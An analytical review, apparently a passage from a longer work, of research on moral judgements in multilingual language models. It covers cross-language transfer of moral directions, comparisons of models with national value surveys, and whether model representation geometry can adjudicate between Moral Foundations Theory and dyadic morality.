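Hämmerl and colleagues built MoralDirection in English, Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. MoralDirection scores sentences along the main direction of variation among good and bad verbs. They machine-translated the verbs and questions, and compared XLM-R, a model trained on text in 100 languages, with a separate model for each language.

They first averaged the vectors of each sentence's tokens, but the results were mostly near random. They then trained the models on pairs of sentences, as in Sentence-BERT, to get more meaningful sentence vectors. The table shows the correlation between the scores and people's answers.

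| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XLM-R, averaged tokens | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Separate models, averaged tokens | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| XLM-R, sentence training | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Separate models, sentence training | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

After sentence training, the method works about as well in the other four languages as in English. But all the correlations are with the same human answers, which Schramowski and colleagues had collected in English on Mechanical Turk. The Arabic figure of 0.77 therefore shows that the Arabic scores resemble the opinions of that group, not necessarily those of Arabic speakers, whom nobody had surveyed separately. The correlations are evidence that the direction transfers to other languages, but they provide almost no evidence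 about culture.

The separate models also agreed closely with one another, at 0.86 to 0.92. This agreement might come from similar moral norms in the five languages, since each model had learned from text in its own language, or from the sentence training, which used translations of one English dataset for all five models. The test statements were also mostly uncontroversial, such as whether one should kill people, and Schramowski and colleagues had not chosen them to bring out cultural differences.

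*Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by the same group, used a version of XLM-R that other researchers had trained on sentences paired with their translations. In this training, the multilingual model learns to give a translation the same vector that an English "teacher" model gives the English sentence. With this version, moral scores in different languages correlated at 0.92 to 0.98. If the training worked perfectly, every translation would get the English sentence's moral score, whatever speakers of the other language believed. Hämmerl and colleagues ask whether such close alignment is desirable when moral norms differ between cultures.

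### Errors that look like cultural differences

Differences between languages are also poor evidence about culture unless someone has ruled out mistakes. Hämmerl and colleagues scored German-English and Czech-English pairs of film subtitles, then read the 500 pairs in each set whose scores differed most. The table gives some of the German examples.

| German subtitle | English subtitle | German-only model | XLM-R in German | XLM-R in English |
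| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hab jemandem einen Gefallen getan. | I did someone a favour. | 0.39 | −0.41 | 0.73 |
| Ich erwürg dich! | I'll strangle you! | −0.41 | 0.90 | −0.62 |
| Pures Gift. | Pure poison. | −0.61 | 0.65 | −0.69 |
| Verräter wie Sie! | Traitors like you! | −0.56 | −0.39 | 0.72 |

"Gift" is the German word for poison, and XLM-R probably confused it with the English word for a present. The German-only model did not make this mistake. XLM-R also gave good scores to Czech sentences containing "vrah" (murderer), possibly because the word resembles the Russian word for doctor. The error in the last row is in English, where the model seems to have treated "like you" as a sign of affection.

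None of this reflects a German or Czech opinion about murder or poison. But reading only the largest differences would tend to turn up errors. A real cultural difference, such as a slightly stricter view of lying, would probably produce a smaller gap, and the group did not examine a sample of smaller gaps.

### Moral foundations after translation

Newer translation systems make far fewer mistakes of this kind. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 51,744 posts from the Moral Foundations Twitter and Reddit corpora into Polish, for about $200. Another run of Claude Sonnet checked about 200 translations from each of ten topics and found no problems in 94.6% of them.

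Skórski then used LaBSE, an encoder built to give similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning in different languages. The average cosine similarity between a post and its translation was 0.889, compared with about 0.30 for unrelated pairs. Centred kernel alignment, which compares the overall arrangement of the posts in the two languages, was 0.860. It equals 1 if the arrangements are identical apart from rotation and scale.

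The most direct test was whether a linear classifier could still detect the moral foundations in Polish. Skórski trained one classifier on the English vectors and another on the Polish vectors, then compared their AUC scores, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Foundation | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
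| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Purity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

The losses are small. Within single topics they were typically about 0.02, and the largest was 0.047, for authority in the tweets about All Lives Matter. Trager and colleagues found that training a classifier on one English corpus and testing it on the other reduced accuracy far more.

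These results show that translation preserves the cues the classifier relies on. They leave open whether Polish speakers would see the same moral concerns, because the Polish posts kept the labels that annotators had given the English ones. An American's tweet about the Baltimore protests still describes an American event from an American point of view after it is translated into Polish. To test for cultural differences, researchers would need posts that Poles wrote, or at least labels from Polish readers.

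Skórski attributes the larger loss for authority to real differences in how Polish discourse expresses it. The data can't support that explanation, since they include no Polish discourse. Words for police, rank or obedience may be harder to translate. Asking Polish readers to label a sample, as Skórski suggests, would help decide between the two explanations.

Each language had its own classifier, so the study also doesn't show whether a direction found in one language works in another. Sauter and Schirmer raised the question of whether a steering vector built from English text would affect answers in another language. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, tested this from Chinese to five other languages. Their twelve "Chinese social values", including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law, are the ones the Chinese government promotes as its core socialist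 values.

DeepSeek's model wrote dilemmas in Chinese based on reports in the *People's Daily*, each with one option that upheld a value and one that sacrificed it. Students checked the dilemmas, and the researchers had the remaining 14,400 translated. Steering with the average difference between the two kinds of option made models favour the value more in Chinese and also in English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish.

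So a direction from one language can change answers in another. But the direction may not be specific to Chinese values, because the options that sacrificed a value typically put personal or short-term gain first. A general direction from selfish to public-spirited conduct could have the same effect. The values also come from an official list and the dilemmas from a language model, so the experiment doesn't measure how closely the answers match Chinese opinion.

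### Comparing models with national surveys

Surveys that ask people in many countries the same questions are a better test of how well a model matches different cultures. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) compared three multilingual models with two such surveys. The World Values Survey covers subjects from religion to migration, and the psychologist Geert Hofstede's survey scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism.

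The researchers chose 13 languages spoken mainly in one country, including Greek, Korean and Vietnamese. They turned each survey question into a sentence with a missing word, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is …", and translated it. The score was the log-probability of "important" minus that of "unimportant". For example, if a model gave the two words probabilities of 20% and 5%, the score would be log(0.20 / 0.05) = 1.39.

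The models' answers to the World Values Survey differed significantly for 42 to 51% of country pairs, but these differences did not match the differences between people's answers. None of the correlations with either survey was statistically significant. For the World Values Survey's questions on ethical values, the three models' correlations were 0.04, −0.02 and 0.03. The models also often disagreed with one another, even when both had been trained on Wikipedia.

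With only 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate match. This is unlikely to matter much for ethical values, where the figures are very close to zero. The scores may also partly reflect grammar and vocabulary. If a language's word for "unimportant" is rare, a model will give it a low probability whatever the topic, and the country will appear to value everything.

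Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, avoided translation by asking English-language models about countries by name. They compared the probabilities the models gave to paired sentences, such as "In [country] getting a divorce is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never justifiable". The World Values Survey supplied average opinions on 19 topics in 55 countries, and a Pew survey covered eight topics in 40 countries.

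GPT-3's scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the World Values Survey and 0.50 with the Pew survey. Asking GPT-3 multiple-choice questions instead gave correlations of 0.35 and 0.66. GPT-3's correlation was 0.85 with the answers that Mechanical Turk workers gave in English to Schramowski and colleagues' questions. The models also did better for rich Western countries than for other countries. GPT-3 overstated how acceptable people in non-Western countries found political violence and a man beating his wife, and understated how acceptable homosexuality and divorce were in rich Western countries.

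Even 0.41 may overstate what GPT-3 had learned about individual countries, because the correlation is calculated across topics and countries together. Suppose divorce scores +0.2 in country A and −0.4 in country B, and stealing scores −0.8 in A and −0.9 in B. A model that gave divorce −0.10 and stealing −0.85 in both countries would have a correlation of 0.87 with these four values. Its scores would reflect which acts people condemn most, without capturing any differences between the countries.

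The same issue affects a more encouraging result. Ramezani and Xu fine-tuned GPT-2 on some of the answers to the World Values Survey and tested it on the rest.

| Left out of training | Correlation before | Correlation after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random pairs of country and topic | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Whole countries | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Whole topics | 0.29 | 0.51 |

A model could achieve much of the 0.76 correlation for unfamiliar countries by learning each topic's average from the other countries. It could not do this for unfamiliar topics, where the correlation was much lower. Correlating scores across countries within each topic would show how well the model captured differences between countries. Training on many countries' norms also lowered GPT-2's correlation with the English answers, which it had matched best, from 0.80 to between 0.70 and 0.72.

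### The moral foundations as a yardstick

Neither survey measures the moral foundations. Psychologists measure them with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which exists in many languages. Hämmerl and colleagues compared their models with published results from the United States, Germany, the Czech Republic and China. Most of the respondents came from universities and leaned left, so they don't represent their countries well.

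The human results complicate any simple link between countries and moral foundations. In the three Western countries, individuals or political camps seemed to differ more than the national averages did. The Chinese sample resembled Western conservatives, who put relatively more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, so a model that matched the average Chinese profile would also be close to the profiles of many Americans.

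None of the models' scores matched the human averages in any country. Even the order of the foundations differed, and the scores varied between languages in ways that did not follow from cultural differences. The researchers had to simplify many of the questions and remove words such as "not", because single negative words strongly affected the models.

A more basic reason to expect a poor match is that the questionnaire measures how much a person cares about each foundation, while MoralDirection measures only how good or bad a sentence is. Averaging the scores of the purity questions therefore shows how approving their wording seems, not how much weight purity should get.

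A fair test would compare differences between countries instead of the profiles themselves. The table shows an invented example, with scores from 1 to 5.

| | Care | Purity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in country A | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| People in country B | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Difference between the countries | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Model in A's language | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Model in B's language | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Difference between the languages | −0.1 | +0.1 |

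The model captures almost none of the one difference between the two countries, which is how much people value purity. Its profiles still look realistic because it ranks care above purity in both languages, as people do in both countries.

### Judgements from speakers of each language

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The researchers took judgements from English speakers, including those in ETHICS, and from Chinese speakers, in CMoralEval, and translated each set into the other languages. They also used UniMoral, which has judgements that people gave in each of the six languages, with 194 items per language.

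The models did best in English on all the English data. On the Chinese data, Russian came first with an F1 of 0.51, and English, Chinese and Spanish followed closely. The task has two possible answers, so guessing would score about the same. Farid and colleagues find it surprising that Chinese had no advantage, but the order of the languages means little if the models could hardly do the task in any of them.

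UniMoral is more informative because it compares each language with its own speakers' answers rather than English speakers' opinions. F1 was still highest in English, at 0.75, followed by 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. With 194 items, chance could explain the differences among Spanish, Chinese and Russian, but not the difference between English and Hindi.

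The Hindi score is too low to be explained by foreign values alone. If the correct answers were evenly split between two options, a model that always chose the first would have a weighted average F1 of 0.33 (0.67 for that option and 0 for the other). The models may have been answering "uncertain", misreading the dilemmas or favouring one option regardless of content. If they were applying English speakers' norms in Hindi, their Hindi answers should match English speakers' judgements of the same dilemmas better than Hindi speakers'. If they match neither, the problem is more likely comprehension.

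Farid and colleagues also studied explanations from Qwen3.5-27B, using another model to label the ethical frameworks in them. Utilitarianism was the most prominent framework in every language except Hindi, where deontology was. The researchers interpreted this as a largely Western style of reasoning that persists across languages. However, several of their prompts name an ethical framework, and one of the Hindi prompts tells the model that it is an expert in utilitarianism, so the labels must partly reflect those instructions. One expert checked 40 of the explanations, in English and Hindi only.

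For the foundations, they tested whether UniMoral annotators' scores on a revised version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire predicted the models' choices. Care did not predict the choices in any of the six languages. Fairness had a negative effect in English and a positive one in Spanish, and no foundation had a significant effect in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi.

Farid and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions have little connection to each community's values. Their method makes that hard to establish, because the models were not given the annotators' scores. Suppose two dilemmas are equally difficult, but the people who judged the first care more about purity. Even a model that perfectly matched the community's average opinion would not reflect that difference in its decisions. A more direct test would compare the six communities' average profiles with the models' profiles in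 the six languages.

### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

When a model gives different verdicts in English and Chinese, the cause could be the language of the dilemma or the language in which the model reasons. Most studies change both at once. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied them separately by also asking models to reason in Chinese about an English dilemma and in English about a Chinese one.

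The study used 847 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from CMoralEval. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Baidu's Ernie 4.5, completed all four combinations of languages. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese.

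For each model, the researchers calculated how often it blamed the narrator. Suppose a model does so in these percentages of cases:

| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English story | 44% | 36% |
| Chinese story | 42% | 35% |

In an invented example, changing the reasoning language lowers the rate by 8 points for English stories and 7 for Chinese ones, an average effect of 7.5. Changing the story's language lowers it by 2 points and 1 point, an average of 1.5. In the actual experiment, the average effects on the Reddit dilemmas were 7.2 points for the reasoning language and 3.5 for the story's language. On the Chinese dilemmas, they were 6.9 and 3.3.

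Li and colleagues conclude that the language a model reasons in matters about twice as much as the language of the story. This is true of the overall rate of blame but not of individual verdicts. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing either language reversed roughly the same number of verdicts. On the Chinese dilemmas, seven of the nine models reversed more verdicts when the story's language changed than when the reasoning language did.

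Both results can be true because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. If changing the story's language turns nine out of 100 verdicts from blame to no blame and seven from no blame to blame, it reverses 16 verdicts but lowers the blame rate by only 2 percentage points. If changing the reasoning language turns 11 to no blame and four to blame, it reverses 15 verdicts and lowers the rate by 7 points. Reasoning in Chinese seems to make verdicts more lenient fairly consistently, while changing the story's language affects them less predictably.

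The push may have little to do with Chinese values. The instruction told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker, which could have led it to act out a role. Telling models to write in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it. The Chinese reasoning was also only about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning tended to accompany lenient verdicts. Some models, especially Chinese ones, often failed to reason in English when asked. Among the models that complied more often, the reasoning language still had the larger effect on the Chinese dilemmas, by a factor of 1.6.

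Li and colleagues then looked at the models' priorities. Five language models rated how strongly each dilemma involved each foundation. The researchers fitted an equation for each model and each combination of languages:

log-odds of blame = β₀ + β₁ × care + β₂ × loyalty + …

The constant β₀ measures how harsh the model is in general, and the other coefficients measure how each foundation changes its verdicts. The constant varied with the reasoning language, but the order of the other coefficients stayed similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Swapping three pairs of neighbours in a ranking of seven coefficients would give about the same correlation.

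Li and colleagues call this a change in severity, not in values. Compared with the human data, the result is evidence against the idea that the models adopt a Chinese moral outlook when they reason in Chinese. If they did, loyalty, authority and purity should become more important, as they were in the Chinese sample that resembled Western conservatives. The evidence is indirect because that sample answered a questionnaire, while the models judged dilemmas.

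Authority again caused difficulty, predicting verdicts differently in the two collections because the Reddit dilemmas are mostly about families and the Chinese ones about institutions. Treating family authority and institutional authority as separate concerns improved the predictions. The apparent difference between Chinese and American views of authority may therefore reflect whether the dilemmas involve parents or employers.

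The study can't show whether Chinese reasoning brings the verdicts closer to Chinese opinion. Reddit users blamed the narrator in 53.6% of their dilemmas, and the figure for the Chinese dilemmas was 50%, but the two sets contain different dilemmas from different sources. Testing this would require Chinese speakers to judge the Reddit dilemmas. People also change their judgements when they use a foreign language, often becoming more utilitarian, so a model whose verdicts depend on language may resemble a bilingual person in this respect.

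### Why the answers differ between languages

Uneven training data explains many of the errors in older models. XLM-R had only 4.4 GB of Czech text, while the Czech-only model had 80 GB, correlated better with the human answers (0.81 against 0.74), and avoided most of XLM-R's mistakes with Czech words. The Arabic-only model, though, had more than four times as much Arabic as XLM-R and did no better, so the amount of text is not the whole explanation. In newer models, the low scores for Hindi and Arabic are also consistent with a shortage of data. But Li and colleagues found large effects in Chinese, which has plenty of training text, and the model most sensitive to the reasoning language was Ernie, from a Chinese company.

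A second explanation is that multilingual models organise other languages around English. Some of Hämmerl and colleagues' results fit this. The correlation between German and English moral scores was 0.95 within XLM-R and 0.89 between the separate models, and for Chinese and English it was 0.94 and 0.91. For Arabic and English, however, both correlations were 0.86, and for Czech and English the correlation was slightly lower within XLM-R than between the separate models. The influence of English was therefore weak or absent in the languages with the least data. It is strongest in models trained to match translations, where it is part of the design.

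Farid and colleagues looked for signs of English influence by searching the training text of OLMo-2-32B for phrases that also appeared in its answers. Among matching documents with a web address, 89% of those for Chinese answers were in Chinese and 85% of those for Spanish answers were in Spanish. For Arabic and Hindi, most of the ten web pages that matched most often were in English. This suggests that the model draws on different material in different languages. But only about 3% of the words in its English answers matched the training text exactly, and the figures for the other languages were similarly low. A shared phrase also doesn't show where a moral judgement came from.

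Translation can also create differences, since one badly chosen verb may change a score, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the recent results. The advantage of English persisted on UniMoral, where no one had translated the judgements. When Li and colleagues replaced their language-model translations of the dilemmas with Google Translate's, the reasoning language still had about twice the effect of the story's language. These checks don't rule out an effect from differences in tone between casual Reddit posts and formal Chinese prose.

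The last difficulty is choosing what to compare. Arabic, Spanish and English are each spoken in many countries, so the language alone doesn't indicate whether a Spanish speaker lives in Madrid or Mexico City. Arora and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing languages largely confined to one country, but that still leaves out minorities and people who have moved abroad. Ramezani and Xu named countries instead, though a model may then repeat what English-speaking outsiders have written about them. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) recommends finer cultural categories for similar reasons. National averages also hide disagreements within a country, as majority labels do.

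Researchers could separate language from culture by asking people in Spain and Mexico about the same dilemmas in Spanish and focusing on those where the two groups disagree. They could then give a model each dilemma in Spanish and in English, naming Spain, Mexico or neither. If the model's answers followed the named country in both languages, it would have learned something about each culture. If they changed with the language but not with the country, the difference would not clearly reflect what people in either country believe.

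## Can a model's geometry decide between theories of morality?

Yu and colleagues found a direction in language models for each moral foundation. They take this as support for the view that human morality consists of several distinct concerns, rather than the view that it is based only on harm. Psychologists have argued over these two views for more than a decade, mostly with questionnaires, so evidence from a new source would be welcome.

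### The rival theories

Graham and colleagues set five conditions for calling a moral concern a foundation. It should appear often in judgements of other people's conduct, trigger quick emotional reactions, occur in most cultures, show signs of being innate, and fit an existing evolutionary explanation.

The main harm-based rival is the theory of dyadic morality. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, proposed that people judge acts by comparing them with a mental template of two minds, an agent who acts on purpose and a victim who suffers. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, illustrate this with a made-up verb in the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Readers don't know what gishing is, but they condemn it because the sentence has an agent, a victim and apparent damage. In the 2018 version of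 the theory, people condemn an act more strongly the more it breaks a norm, arouses negative feelings and seems harmful.

In dyadic morality, the harm only has to be perceived, and the victim can be a soul, a family or the social order. Schein and Gray therefore accept that people hold many values, and they compare the foundations of moral foundations theory (MFT) to genres of music, which describe varieties without explaining them. Suppose someone condemns a man who burns his country's flag in private. Under MFT, an intuition about loyalty can produce that verdict directly, whereas under dyadic morality, the man seems to the person condemning him to be hurting someone, perhaps the soldiers who died for the flag.

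Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019), in *Mapping morality with a compass*, agree with MFT that there are several moral domains but derive a different list. They use game theory, the mathematics of situations where each person's best choice depends on what others do, to identify seven ways of solving problems of cooperation.

| Domain | Problem it solves | Typical wrong | Place in MFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
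| Family | Sharing resources with relatives | Neglecting one's children | None of its own |
| Group | Coordinating with others | Treason | Loyalty |
| Reciprocity | People who take without giving | Ingratitude | Under fairness |
| Heroism | Settling conflicts by showing strength | Cowardice | None |
| Deference | Settling conflicts by giving way | Disrespect | Authority |
| Fairness | Dividing a disputed resource | Favouritism | Fairness |
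| Property | Deciding who keeps a resource | Theft | None of its own |

Care and purity match no single type of cooperation, so Curry and colleagues predict that neither is a coherent domain.

MFT's supporters have also changed the list. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues used data from 25 populations to split fairness into equality and proportionality. A firm that pays everyone the same although one person did most of the work respects equality but violates proportionality. Someone can value both, so they are not opposite ends of a scale.

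### Criticisms of MFT and the replies

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, one of MFT's founders, described the foundations as "little switches in the brain". Schein and Gray argue that separate switches should produce separate judgements, just as sugar tastes sweet without tasting salty. They point out that people's judgements of harm and purity correlate at above 0.87, and that authority and loyalty correlate at 0.88 on the original questionnaire. MFT's founders now defend only a "minimal" version of the idea, which Schein and Gray say no longer makes a testable prediction. But high correlations don't prove that a single mechanism is responsible. Some people are stricter than others about every kind of wrong, which would make the scores correlate even if five mechanisms produced them.

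Another dispute about innateness concerns how moral foundations are measured. A study that used two questions per foundation suggested that people's foundations, unlike their political ideology, are neither stable nor heritable. On the website of his book The Righteous Mind, Haidt replied that such short measures are too unreliable to show this. When researchers measure a trait twice, the correlation they observe is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the reliability of the measure. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the reliability is 0.3, they will observe about 0.27, and a stable trait will look unstable. Haidt's reply weakens the study's evidence against innateness, but it isn't evidence that the foundations are innate.

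MFT's supporters also cite wrongs that seem to harm nobody, such as eating a dead pet. Schein and Gray answer that people do see harm in these acts, and that perceived harm statistically accounts for much of the link between finding an act disgusting and condemning it. Defenders of MFT, writing on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, called the harm theory parsimonious but asked whether it was too good to be true. The harm theory also holds that judging an act wrong makes it seem harmful, so finding perceived harm in every condemned act doesn't show that people saw the harm before they condemned the act.

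Other critics question what the categories measure. *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition* (Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues, 2020) linked loyalty, authority and purity to needs such as reducing uncertainty and threat. On this view, these three "binding" foundations partly reflect the motives behind political conservatism.

The original questionnaire has also performed poorly outside the West. Atari and colleagues acknowledge that the five-factor model, in which answers vary along five dimensions, fitted the data much less well than is usually required. They also cite a study of 27 societies in which response patterns differed too much for scores to be compared. Five factors still fitted better than one or two, though. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* (2019) supports the same structure with data from 30 societies, and Atari and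 colleagues wrote their new questionnaire to fix the known problems. The rival list has had problems too. Curry and colleagues report that their data supported seven factors rather than MFT's five, but *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* notes that only one part of their questionnaire originally fitted well.

Brain imaging has not settled the matter. Supporters of the harm theory can point to studies from 2022 and 2024, summarised by Yu and colleagues, in which different moral concerns activated overlapping parts of the brain. But a finer analysis of the activity patterns could still distinguish the concerns, and supporters of MFT can point to that result.

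### Why the categories were likely to separate

A researcher who believes that every wrong is a perceived harm could sort harmful acts into harms to children, animals, old people, communities and souls. Texts about each kind of victim would use different words and describe different scenes. A direction built from each set would therefore almost certainly separate its texts from the others, but this would not refute the harm theory.

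The same applies to texts sorted by foundation, and Yu and colleagues used unusually clear-cut ones. Each vignette violates a single foundation, and each Reddit comment had one confident label, so the experiment left out many of the texts in which concerns overlap. The good separation among the remaining texts shows that the models can distinguish between clear cases, which a harm theorist can accept.

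Yu and colleagues' results would also count against the pluralist theories if geometry could decide the question. Both MFT and Curry and colleagues treat loyalty and authority as distinct, but the two nearly coincided in every model. Purity was usually separate, although Curry and colleagues predict that it is not a coherent domain. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care. Yu and colleagues attribute some of this closeness to how the models were trained, and caution that the geometry is not a direct test of MFT. That is reasonable, but if training can push foundations together for reasons unrelated to human psychology, it can also push them apart, so Yu and colleagues can't count the separations as evidence about people while setting the near-coincidences aside.

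In their discussion of limitations, which is more careful than their conclusion, they write that it remains unclear how the geometry they found relates to dyadic morality.

### Two readings of the shared component

Reblitz-Richardson found that the directions for six foundations had an average cosine of 0.26. An idealised version of this result is easy to write down. Let s be a component that all six directions share, and let dᵢ be the part specific to foundation i. If s and all the dᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, each direction is

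uᵢ = 0.51s + 0.86dᵢ

and the cosine between any two is 0.51² = 0.26.

A pluralist can read s as moral relevance and the dᵢ as the moral foundations, while a harm theorist can read s as perceived harm and the dᵢ as different kinds of agent, victim and damage. Schein and Gray expect this sort of pattern because they hold that moral concerns can differ descriptively but share basic ingredients.

Evidence favours one theory over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Suppose the chance of finding distinct directions with a shared component was 90% under pluralism and 80% under the harm theory. Someone who began by thinking the two theories equally likely should then put the probability of pluralism at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%. Cosines near 1 would have counted against pluralism, and cosines near 0 against the harm theory, but the measured cosines fell in between.

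The shared component could also be emotional, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. This matters for the psychology too, because Schein and Gray count negative feeling, along with harm, as part of moral judgement. In *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022) divide feeling into bodily arousal and appraisals, such as how disgusting something seems.

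Researchers could test the harm reading with sentences that vary the agent and the victim separately: "The man struck the girl", "The branch struck the girl", "The man struck the wall" and "The branch struck the wall". Suppose that replacing only the wall with the girl in the last sentence raises its score on s by 1, and replacing only the branch with the man also raises it by 1. If s adds up signs of suffering and intention, the first sentence should score 2 points above the last. If s represents the template of an agent hurting a victim, the difference should be much more than 2 points. The harm theory would gain further support if purity violations with no obvious victim scored higher on s the more harmful people thought they were.

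### A fairer comparison

To compare the theories, researchers should begin with texts not chosen to fit any of them, such as a random sample of moral complaints. Annotators would label every text under each scheme: MFT's original list, the revised list, the seven types of cooperation, and ratings of the agent, the victim and the damage. The researchers would then use the same method to build directions for each scheme from half the texts, and test them on the other half, which would ideally come from a different source.

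The test also needs a target that favours none of the theories, such as people's judgements of which two acts are wrong for similar reasons. Pairs of acts that the theories classify differently would be especially useful. For example, failing to return a favour and taking the larger share of a cake both concern fairness in MFT, but Curry and colleagues assign the first to reciprocity and the second to fairness. If people and models consistently treated such acts as different, even when the topic and wording were similar, that would support the longer list.

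Seven categories can usually capture more variation than five, whatever they are, so the researchers should include sets of five, six and seven categories based only on topic. Suppose the cooperation scheme accounts for 14% of the variation in people's similarity judgements on new texts, MFT for 12%, and seven ordinary topics for 15%. The longer moral list would have captured more variation than the shorter one, but neither would have captured more than the topics did.

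Researchers can already analyse text using categories from other theories. The University of Oxford's *About the Lab* lists a 2024 study by Alfano, Cheong and Curry that used machine reading to look for moral universals in 256 societies.

### The missing groups

MFT's division into individualising and binding foundations seems to offer a more specific prediction. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether care, fairness and liberty formed one group, and loyalty, authority and purity the other. The test statistic was the average cosine within the groups minus the average between them. At layer 7 of the smaller OLMo model, the published cosines average about 0.265 within the groups and 0.260 between them, which is almost no difference.

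The test checks whether such a difference could be due to chance by comparing MFT's split with every other way of dividing six foundations into two groups of three. There are 20 ways to choose three foundations, but choosing care, fairness and liberty gives the same split as choosing the other three, so there are only ten distinct splits. The p-value is the share of these ten, including MFT's own, that do at least as well as MFT's. At layer 7, MFT's split ranks fourth, so p is 4/10 = 0.40.

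Even if MFT's split had ranked first, p would have been 1/10 = 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test could not have produced a significant result however strongly the model grouped the foundations. Across this model's layers, p ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. Reblitz-Richardson therefore reports no evidence of the two groups, but does not claim to have shown that they are absent.

Using the five original foundations would not help, because they can also be divided into groups of two and three in only ten ways. Adding liberty to the revised list would give seven foundations and 35 possible splits into groups of three and four, so p could fall to 0.03. Alternatively, resampling the sentences many times would give a range for the difference between the two averages, showing how precisely the experiment measured the grouping in one model.

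A clear result would still be weak evidence for or against MFT. The two groups of foundations describe which concerns people tend to endorse together, and Atari and colleagues found that the relations between foundations differ across cultures, so there may be no single human pattern for a model to match.

### From moral language to moral truth

Language models learn from what people write, but MFT and dyadic morality differ on what happens in people's minds before they write. Suppose someone posts that a sex shop near a school is disgusting and will damage the children. According to MFT, an intuition about purity may have produced the verdict, and the writer then added the harm to children to justify it. According to dyadic morality, the writer condemned the shop because it seemed to threaten the children. Both accounts predict the same post, so a model trained on millions like it could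 learn the same vectors whichever account is correct.

Psychologists can get closer to the cause of people's moral verdicts through experiments, for instance by changing how harmful an act seems and checking whether the verdicts change. A model's geometry could still suggest which distinctions are worth testing. If reciprocity and fairness were far apart in many models, researchers would have good reason to ask people about them separately.

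Finding out how people make moral judgements would not settle which judgements are right. If a society wrote constantly about family honour and had dozens of words for insults to it, a model trained on its texts would probably have a clear direction for honour, and psychologists might find that honour drives people's moral judgements there. Someone could accept both findings and still object to killing over an insult.
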